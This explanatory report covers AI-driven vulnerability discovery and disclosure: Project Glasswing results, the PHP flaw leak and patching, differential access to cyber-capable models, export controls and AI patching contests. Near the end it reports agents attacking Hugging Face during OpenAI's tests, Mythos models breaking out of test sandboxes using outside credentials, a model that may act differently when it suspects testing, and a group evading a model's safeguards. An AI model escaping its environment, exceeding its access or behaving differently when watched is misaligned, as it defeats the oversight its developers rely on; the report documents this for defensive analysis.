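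Withholding a flaw's details for 45 days after its patch is released helps only if attackers are slow to work out the flaw from the patch. AI has already cut this work to hours for some serious flaws. If attackers can routinely work that fast, the delay protects users only from the less capable ones.

### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to release. About 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software took part. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own code, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than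 human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

In June the company announced that about 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries, would join. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they include power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which were mostly missing from the first group. Each must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose 200 organisations, but Anthropic also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

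The partners could repair their own code, but much of the software that they and everyone else rely on is open source, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic therefore used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May those had got this far:

| Stage, for flaws rated high or critical | Number | Share |
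|---|---|---|
| The model flagged them | 6,202 | |
| A security firm or Anthropic checked them | 1,752 | 28% of those flagged |
| The check showed a real flaw | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| The check confirmed high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| Maintainers received a report | 530 | Includes some that nobody had checked |
| Maintainers released a patch | 75 | 14% of those reported |

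Repair is the bottleneck among these stages. Anthropic gives two reassuring reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the 90 days had not yet passed, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers released without announcing them. The third reason is that maintainers were overloaded. Several said they had very little spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

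More flaws seem to have been waiting for a check than for a patch, with 4,450 flagged flaws still unchecked and 455 reported ones still unpatched. But Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws, and sending them all would have nearly tripled the maintainers' backlog. Six outside firms were already checking flaws, and it is easier to find more people for that than for patching, because changing a program safely takes somebody who knows it well.

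Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Customers used Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans their code and suggests fixes, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws may have been less serious than the 75 in the table, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to these customers not having to wait for volunteers.

Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. The true average is higher if that figure leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch. Even two weeks is a lot for a small project. Anthropic expected this scan to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws, or about four per project. Maintainers who patch them one at a time would need about eight weeks, which is within 90 days. But some projects will have more than four, the scan flagged an average of about 23 flaws of all severities per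 project, and others are sending reports too.

### A weakness left for two years

About 70% of websites whose programming language is known use PHP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which pays developers to maintain the language, has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

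Outside auditors examined PHP's code for two months in 2024. The budget covered only the most critical parts, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While working on the auditors' findings, one of the Foundation's developers noticed signs of another weakness, in how PHP handles certain errors.

@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a Japanese article based on the Foundation's later post-mortem, explains why nobody fixed the vulnerability. No one had shown how to attack it, and other problems looked more pressing. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, making it easier to crash servers, or forcing changes on people who maintained add-ons. The security team wanted to agree on one fix but never did. The Foundation has since called this a "structural failure".

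On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP that OpenAI paid for through its Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August Calif reported that an attacker could use the weakness from 2024 to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. On 24 August the Google-owned security company Wiz reported another way to attack PHP, and OpenAI reported a further one in September. According to Wiz, every version of PHP from the past decade had at least one of the two flaws that emerged from this work. No attacker is known to have used either flaw during that decade, but three groups reported ways to attack PHP within two weeks in August.

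This is strong evidence that rediscovery is no longer slow, although the groups were not entirely independent. *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif and Wiz both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers could have used the same model. Calif says it needed only generally available models and no special tools.

OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. According to The Vanguard USA, Wiz's Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that the bug had gone unfixed because an attacker could not use it, "at least, not a human one". These accounts are consistent if people knew where to look and AI helped turn a suspicion into a working attack. If so, maintainers can no longer safely delay fixing a weakness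 just because it looks too hard to exploit.

### The leak and the early release

The PHP team made repairing the flaws its top priority on 11 August. It planned to release the fix on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report and well within the usual 90 days. By then, the companies that package PHP for their own users also knew about the flaws, because they needed the fix in advance to prepare updates.

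It came out two days early. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, named after the flaws' nickname, combines the post-mortem's timeline with Fastly's own records of web traffic:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online, with a wrong severity score and release time |
| 19:30 | PHP announces that a fix is coming and moves the release forward by a day |
| About 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working, and copies circulate after it deletes the original |
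| About 23:00 | Protective advice that a few infrastructure providers had received may have leaked |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |

The leak apparently began with a misunderstanding, because word of the embargo was lost as the news passed from person to person. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a self-employed consultant posted the CVE numbers on the Hacker News forum to alert other PHP users to an important update. The consultant later apologised and said that a contact had denied there was any embargo, because her own contact had told her there was none.

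The usual tools do little to prevent this. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that GitHub's system for private reports has no field for an embargo or publication date, so the maintainer and the finder must track the date themselves.

Chainguard had received the fix early so that it could prepare its own packages. It published them more than six hours before the release, which gave attackers something to analyse while most users still had no fix. The Foundation accused the company of ignoring weeks of coordinated work, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said he had decided to publish after talking to several researchers, and had given the fix to everyone, not just customers. He had some reason to think the secret was already out, since the video was circulating. iTnews' *Critical flaws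 strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) adds that a researcher had posted what he claimed were full details and attack code, although nobody had confirmed that the code worked.

In the first days, the visible disruption came from defenders' precautions rather than from attackers, as many organisations took services offline without waiting for the fix. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, advised them to consider isolating websites that they could not patch at once. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia also went offline, and that Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its own advice on the flaws.

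### Did attackers get in?

Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after disclosure and millions by early the next day, according to Cybernews' *PHP’s nightmare is far from over*. Counts like these can be misleading. About a third of the traffic Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws was labelled by its senders as defensive checks. Fastly also tested two patterns that defenders were using to recognise attacks on PHP. In the hour it measured, 98.6% of matches for one pattern and 99.9% for the other came from attacks on an unrelated flaw. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that much of the attack code in circulation came from people who had used AI and lacked the expertise to make it work.

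Most of the apparent contradictions between reports of successful attacks come from their dates and from what they count. As of 24 October, security companies had confirmed no successful attack. Two days later, Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported the first one, against a decoy server that a researcher had set up to record attacks. A second expert confirmed it. The attack proved that attackers had a working method, but the decoy had no real users to harm.

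Reports of the break-ins that followed differ on their scale. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes a campaign that took deep control of 25 servers apparently linked to the US government. Check Point reported attacks on its own security gateways from 30 October, in which intruders installed backdoors and destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). In mid-November ITPro wrote of "only a handful of confirmed break-ins", mainly through Palo Alto firewalls with administration pages left open to the internet. A few days later, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported dozens of compromised firewalls and a breach of a US government-affiliated network by hackers with suspected links to China. Some of these accounts may describe the same incidents,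 and a single break-in can involve many machines, so "a handful" and "dozens" can both be right.

Attackers therefore did succeed, but probably on dozens of machines rather than millions of websites. An attack that works in a laboratory is hard to repeat on servers that are all set up differently. The true number could be higher because, according to Fastly, a successful attempt can look the same as a failed one from outside. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026) reports that Japan's computer emergency centre also warned owners that finding no traces does not prove a server is safe.

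Amazon says one of its decoys recorded an attack using these flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak. If Amazon identified it correctly, somebody had either learned about the flaws early or found them independently. Either would be worrying for any embargo of several months, but a single attempt is weak evidence when so much other traffic looks similar.

### Where the delays were

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process in some ways a model of cooperation between security researchers and AI companies, until it broke down at the moment of release. The evidence suggests that the embargo worked fairly well. Several groups kept the secret for ten weeks, and although it got out 23 hours before the fix was released, nobody has reported a successful attack in that time. The longer delays came before the embargo, when the project spent two years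 unable to choose a fix, and after it, when owners were slow to install one.

The internet-scanning company Censys at first estimated that 45.7 million PHP installations were vulnerable. About 29 million were still vulnerable on 4 November, according to Tom's Hardware. On 19 November Cybernews reported that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched, or at least 25 million. So owners patched nearly 17 million installations in the first two weeks but at most about four million in the next two. These figures are rough, because 62% of PHP servers do not report their version and some fixes leave the version number unchanged. But one would expect a sharp slowdown once the attentive owners had finished patching.

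Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the PHP project no longer supported. The project published minimal source-code fixes for a few of these versions, which was unusual, but no finished updates. Owners of old versions had to build an update from these fixes themselves or find someone who had. Anthropic's figures for open-source software stop when a patch appears, so they don't cover the later stage that left most PHP servers exposed.

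On 19 November PHP fixed another 18 flaws, seven of them critical, and the security firm Depthfirst had found at least one of those with AI. The critical flaws affected only unusual setups, so the project fixed them in its ordinary four-week cycle. It had done the same with a related flaw that it made public on 23 October. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) shows that the project told users to switch off one feature until the next regular release.

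### Changing the method

Some people want shorter disclosure deadlines. Tom's Hardware argues that AI has already made the 90-day window pointless. If three groups can report attacks on the same software within two weeks, a long embargo may mostly keep defenders from learning about them. But some repairs are slow even when everyone is trying. PHP's took 71 days, so a 30-day deadline would have made the attack public on 10 September, 41 days before there was a fix. A very short deadline would also encourage hurried patches, which can cause outages.

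It would be easier to shorten the 45 days after a patch, since skilled attackers can study the patch anyway. But the PHP case is a reason for caution, because much of the attack code that circulated did not work, and full details might have helped attackers fix it while tens of millions of servers were still unpatched.

Another proposal is to keep the deadlines and make reports easier to act on. PHP's security team published 15 flaws after July 2026, but it also received more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If each took two hours to dismiss, together they would have taken at least five working weeks, for a project with one full-time employee. Finders could be expected to confirm a flaw before reporting it and to include a fix. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an engineer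 uses AI to find possible flaws in popular PHP software and prepares a test that demonstrates each one. The maintainers then decide whether it is a security problem and disclose it on their own schedule.

Checking takes work, though, and this reform moves that work to the finder. Anthropic had checked only 28% of its serious candidate flaws by late May. It also sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked reports at their request, presumably because some would rather have a rough warning early. An attached fix saves only some of the work, because somebody who knows the program still has to decide whether the fix is safe. In 2024, choosing among several possible fixes delayed PHP's developers. A test that demonstrates a flaw also gives attackers a head start if it leaks.

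Network providers can protect websites before their owners install a patch. A company such as Cloudflare can block requests that resemble an attack before they reach a site. Cloudflare switched on protection against the PHP flaws about nine hours before disclosure, including for non-paying customers, according to The Vanguard USA. This is the quickest of the four reforms to implement, and it helps owners who would otherwise do nothing for months.

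Asking infrastructure providers to block attack requests means telling more people about the flaw while it is still secret. If each organisation that knows has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret is 61% with 50 organisations and 13% with 200. The post-mortem describes a suspected leak of advice to infrastructure providers on the evening of 20 October. Attack tools appeared about five hours later, but the video was already circulating, so nobody can tell whether the leak or the video helped the attackers. Blocking requests is only a stopgap, since attackers may find a route that the rules do not cover. It also does not protect equipment that receives traffic directly, and many of the confirmed victims in this case were firewalls and gateways of that kind.

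Paying more maintainers would address the shortage that Anthropic's figures show. The PHP Foundation (2026) set up a security team in May with a grant from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. The Foundation said its funding let several people work on the flaws full-time during the crisis, eventually through weekends and around the clock. It has since hired more people to assess reports and repair flaws, and has asked for lasting support from hosting companies, cloud providers and public institutions that rely on PHP.

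The sums involved are small compared with the number of users. A charge of five cents a year on each of 50 million servers would raise $2.5 million. But PHP is free, so each company can leave others to pay, and a grant to PHP does not help the hundreds of other projects in Anthropic's scan. New staff also need time to learn a large, old program. Money might not have settled the 2024 argument either, because the team was waiting for unanimous agreement. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that the project now plans to decide by majority and to bring in the Foundation's leaders earlier when a repair is difficult. That reform costs almost nothing and might have got the first flaw fixed before any AI model could exploit it.

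## Limiting who can use the strongest cyber capabilities

Disclosing flaws under an embargo works only if attackers don't find the same flaws in the meantime. AI developers can reduce that risk by giving defenders access to their strongest models before the public. How much this helps depends on how soon attackers get a comparable model and how many flaws defenders fix before then.

### The case for differential access

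Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than others. The term comes from a 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes the aim as making the gap between defenders' and attackers' abilities as wide as possible. That involves getting capabilities to defenders as well as withholding them from attackers.

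The argument begins with the fact that a tool for finding weaknesses in a network is as useful to a burglar as to the owner. A developer that considers only the possible harm may withhold such a tool from everybody. Attackers could still wait for an open-weight model, steal a closed one or, if they work for a capable state, build their own. Defenders would then face the new attacks without ever having used the new tools. But if the developer releases the tool to everyone at once, defenders get no head start. The 2025 report sets out three approaches, which shade into one another:

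| Approach | Suited to | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities, such as those open models already have | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium- and higher-risk abilities | Vetted users, in tiers | Vetting is slow and may favour rich organisations |
| Deny by default | The highest risks, such as giving a small gang a state's abilities | A few closely monitored defenders | Most defenders go without |

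To choose between these approaches, a developer rates the model's skill in each area of hacking from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state) and uses the highest score. It then considers how much depends on each defender and how safely that defender could use the model. The maker of an operating system ranks near the top for access because its fixes reach millions of machines and it can guard its access well. A water utility matters too, but it may have nobody who can use the model. Even under the strictest approach, the model's operator could help the utility by running simulated attacks on its network and reporting the results.

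### How developers apply it

OpenAI ties its restrictions to two levels of cyber capability. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

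OpenAI's models went from High to Critical cyber capability in about seven months. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the score of OpenAI's models on hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. The company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model was. The thresholds use words such as "many" and "hardened", which leave room for judgement, and OpenAI applies them to its own products.

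OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

Other defenders apply through Daybreak, a programme that OpenAI introduced in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). It has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests to general models, which is enough for most defensive work. But the models have also learned in training to refuse some requests, and they still do so without the filters. Daybreak Red offers models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login,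 that each model completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, then, Blue is hardly different from ordinary access.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names: Fable 5.2, which is widely available, and Mythos 5.2, which is for vetted users. When somebody asks Fable to write an exploit, a filter blocks the request and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic can therefore sell the model's other abilities to everyone, but the public is protected only while the filter works.

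Since the start of October, both companies have mostly widened access. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security teams its strongest models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and checking software for flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised practice attacks, though the model still blocks actions that could cause physical damage or mass disruption. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, calls the third tier Specialized Access and says the change opened Mythos 5.1 to applicants beyond a limited set of verified American organisations.

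OpenAI followed on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, which went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. Fable 5.2, released the same month, blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than its predecessor in early testing, though Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. By the end of November, verified security teams in the American public sector could also use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026).

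### How long the head start lasts

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. AISI estimates that two leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon used a figure of about eight months for the gap. If AISI's range holds, an open-weight model will match Astra on those tasks between January and April 2027.

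The lag also varies by skill. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a July 2026 test by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step company network once in ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it gained full control in none of the 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. Holding models back therefore seems to delay attacks on well-protected software longer than attacks on weakly defended networks.

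Some attackers will not have to wait for an open model. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 got past the safeguards of a closed model, and a leading state may develop its own model.

Whether four months is long enough depends on how quickly owners install fixes. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day of a 17-week head start. If the fix is ready in two weeks, the average for serious flaws in Project Glasswing, owners have 15 weeks to install it. If it takes ten weeks, as PHP's did, they have seven.

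| What needs the fix | Measured time to install | With 15 weeks left | With seven weeks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP websites that a hosting company updates | 96% within two days | Enough | Enough |
| Windows workstations | Median of about two weeks | Enough for most | Enough for most |
| Windows servers | Median of more than a month | Probably enough for most | Enough for perhaps half |
| PHP on cloud servers that owners update themselves | 23% after two weeks | Doubtful | Too short for many |
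| Network appliances | Sometimes more than a year | Too short for the slowest | Too short for the slowest |
| Equipment whose maker has stopped issuing fixes | Never | No help | No help |

Four months is therefore long enough for browser makers, cloud companies, their customers and well-run office networks. It is too short for many organisations that maintain their own servers, and no delay would be long enough for an unsupported controller in a pumping station. A seven-month lag would add 13 weeks, which would mainly help the slower server owners.

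Owners who are slow to install fixes face even more risk than this table shows, because attackers can use older models to work out a flaw from its published fix. Withholding a 2026 model protects people while a flaw is secret, but does much less for those who haven't installed a published fix.

However, defenders can regain their head start with each new model if they get it first and open models remain several months behind. They would have to search for vulnerabilities again each time, and each search would produce more fixes to install.

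Ee and Kraprayoon compare access restrictions to a pandemic lockdown, which buys time, but that time is wasted if nobody develops and distributes a vaccine. In cyber defence, the equivalent of a vaccine is tools that ordinary organisations can use, and people to install them.

### Defenders who are refused or left out

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the safeguards from open-weight models (TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). Researchers often have to write a working exploit to convince a maintainer that a flaw is serious, and the filters screen for exploit writing.

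A filter that judges only the request will stop many honest people, because criminals are rare. Suppose one security request in 1,000 comes from a criminal, and the filter stops 95% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 950 criminal ones and about 50,000 legitimate ones. OpenAI and Anthropic now check who is asking, which is a sensible response, but independent researchers still don't get equal treatment. OpenAI accepts individuals into Daybreak Red. Anthropic admits them to Defense Access if they have a record of finding flaws, but it reserves Red Team Access for organisations, so people who work alone testing networks for a living still have a fair complaint.

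Small operators have a different problem, because a utility with one IT employee gains little from permission to use a model. The companies have tried to help. Defense Access is open to infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. OpenAI has committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services around the world. If 100,000 organisations shared that equally, each would get $10,000, which would not pay an engineer for long.

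Ee and Kraprayoon think governments will have to pay for much of the rest. They want teams of engineers to work inside utilities and hospitals, and national laboratories to test new tools on simulated control systems before anyone connects them to real ones. They also suggest starting with cloud companies and security firms that already serve many customers. This seems the most practical suggestion, since a small utility needs a supplier with a strong model more than the model itself.

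### Export controls and the countries left out

The US government has already shown that it can cut off foreign users. Woodward and Rogoyski write that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, reportedly after someone found a way around the models' safeguards. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone.

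On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with tighter safeguards. The department had published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

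The order was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, and lawyers described it as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. An earlier rule would have controlled the export of the most advanced closed models' parameters, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 before its main obligations took effect. A June 2026 executive order also set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. None of these measures requires a developer to give any particular defender access to its models. In July, the administration was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia publicly argued that defenders need open models.

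Developers can reply that they have given many foreign defenders access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that AISI received Mythos, and that by June Anthropic had offered it to the EU. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency, the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. The EU agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, all of which now have fixes.

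These are all American allies or partners. Other countries still benefit when someone fixes a program used worldwide, such as Windows, but they benefit less where they rely on local software. M.E.Doc, the accounting program through which NotPetya spread, was used mainly in Ukraine, and an American company searching its own code would never have looked at it.

Dependent countries can also keep copies of open-weight models and the computers to run them, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. This would give them a weaker tool that no foreign government could switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the precedent of Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built despite decades of alliance with the United States.

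### Who decides who is protected

Access programmes leave private companies to decide which hospitals and power companies get the best protection. The public may not know who was chosen, as with Astra's first testers. Restricting access also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model is as dangerous, or as useful, as its seller claims.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that ever tighter restrictions concentrate power in a few hands, and calls for more resilient systems and more open AI instead. Resilience is worth having under any access policy, but openness conflicts with giving defenders a head start, because attackers can download an open model on the same day defenders can.

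Handing the decision to governments would, at least in principle, make somebody publicly accountable for it. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* proposes this in part, calling for a federal strategy to ensure that agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators have capable, affordable models. But the June order shows that a government can also act suddenly and without explanation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that calling access a national security matter takes it out of ordinary politics, where people expect debate, disclosure and oversight.

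Publishing the criteria for access would partly address both complaints, whoever makes the decisions. Anthropic already says which kinds of organisation qualify for Defense Access and aims to answer applications within days. Letting organisations it turns down appeal to an independent body would address more of these complaints.

### Theft of the model

A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without filters or monitoring, which would immediately end the head start gained by limiting access. IAPS has urged the White House to strengthen protection of parameters, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*. In August OpenAI said it was adding encryption and other protections for its more capable models and had paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules.

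A developer can let more defenders use a model without making more copies of its parameters. Customers normally send requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so a thief who breaks into a hospital's network gets an account that the developer can close. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September, and Anthropic has given Defense Access customers until 15 December to adopt logins that resist phishing. But having more users makes it easier to copy a model indirectly, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Ee and Kraprayoon consider this "profoundly difficult to stop".

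Access tiers also don't stop a model from acting without permission inside the company that developed it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's tests, so no customer check would have stopped them. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened environment on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 3.1% of the scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect a test, so it may behave differently when it believes the system is real.

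## Using AI to find, fix and rewrite software

Early access to a strong model helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws it finds and get people to install the fixes. AI can now do part of this work, and most projects so far use it to repair flaws one at a time. Some researchers want to go further and use it to rewrite software so that whole classes of flaw cannot occur, or to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification.

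### The steps of a repair

A repair has five steps:

1. Find code that looks wrong.
2. Confirm the flaw, usually by producing an input that makes the program crash or misbehave.
3. Write a patch.
4. Test that the patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else.
5. Deploy the patch to the machines that run the program.

AI is good at finding flaws and writing patches because a computer can often check the result. For example, a computer can detect whether an input crashes a program, so an AI system can try thousands of inputs and keep the ones that do. It can also write a patch quickly. Testing the patch is harder, because a project's own tests cover only part of what its users rely on, and someone who knows the program usually has to judge whether a change is right. Deployment still depends mostly on people, who have to find a time when the service can stop and sometimes need a regulator's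 approval.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the first four steps in a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at institutions that fielded finalists, describe the design in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Each team's system worked for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI credits. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Most were newly written so that the AI models could not have memorised them. A patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Teams gained more points for speed and lost some for frequent mistakes.

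In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). No single system found all 54. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Some reports give lower percentages for the final because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws.

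The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software, and by March 2026 they had found another 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

DARPA's average cost of about $152 is per successful task, not per repaired flaw. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could be a proof, a patch, a correct assessment of someone else's report, or a bundle linking these. The presentation gives total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,400 successes at $152 each. There were only 63 planted flaws, so many of these successes must have been repeats. Dividing total spending by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 per flaw. That figure includes the cost of all the searching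 and of several teams repairing the same flaw, so one efficient system could probably repair a flaw for less.

The contest tested engineering as much as AI. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, a conventional fuzzer with no AI found 34 of the 63 flaws. AI helped most when an input had to follow a complicated format, or when the task pointed to a recent change in the code. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running while others failed. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the competing systems. A utility with one IT employee would struggle to keep such a system running.

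### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two AI agents: Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and a minimal patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Experts then reviewed the patches that let the program build, stopped the known attack and passed the project's own tests. They judged 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the patching agent (46%) to be wrong. Among the more accurate finalists in the contest, the share of wrong patches was 16–21%.

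Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent might add an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw but not the rest. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but gave its pictures the wrong colours at the edges, and another introduced a memory leak.

A wrong patch can be worse than none, because the software's owner thinks the flaw is fixed. If a tool with a 16% error rate repaired the 1,094 serious flaws that Anthropic had confirmed in open-source software by May 2026, about 175 of the repairs would be wrong. The two agents used models from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But tests will still catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to check for.

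The more accurate finalists tended to recheck each patch against several attacks, run random inputs through the repaired program, or have an AI model review the patch. Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory went further and set two AI agents against each other. A "red" agent broke into a web application and reported how it had done so. A "blue" agent used the report to write a patch, restarted the application and checked that it still worked. The red agent then attacked the patched version, and the cycle continued for five rounds.

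A defence counted as successful only if the attack failed and the service still worked. The red-and-blue system's success rate started below that of a comparison system whose agents cooperated, but overtook it in the third round, at 80%, and reached 90% in the fifth. Up to 60% of the cooperating agents' repairs stopped the attack by breaking the service, while none of the red-and-blue system's repairs did. The red-and-blue system also used over 18% fewer tokens, because the blue agent could use the attack reports to work out where to look.

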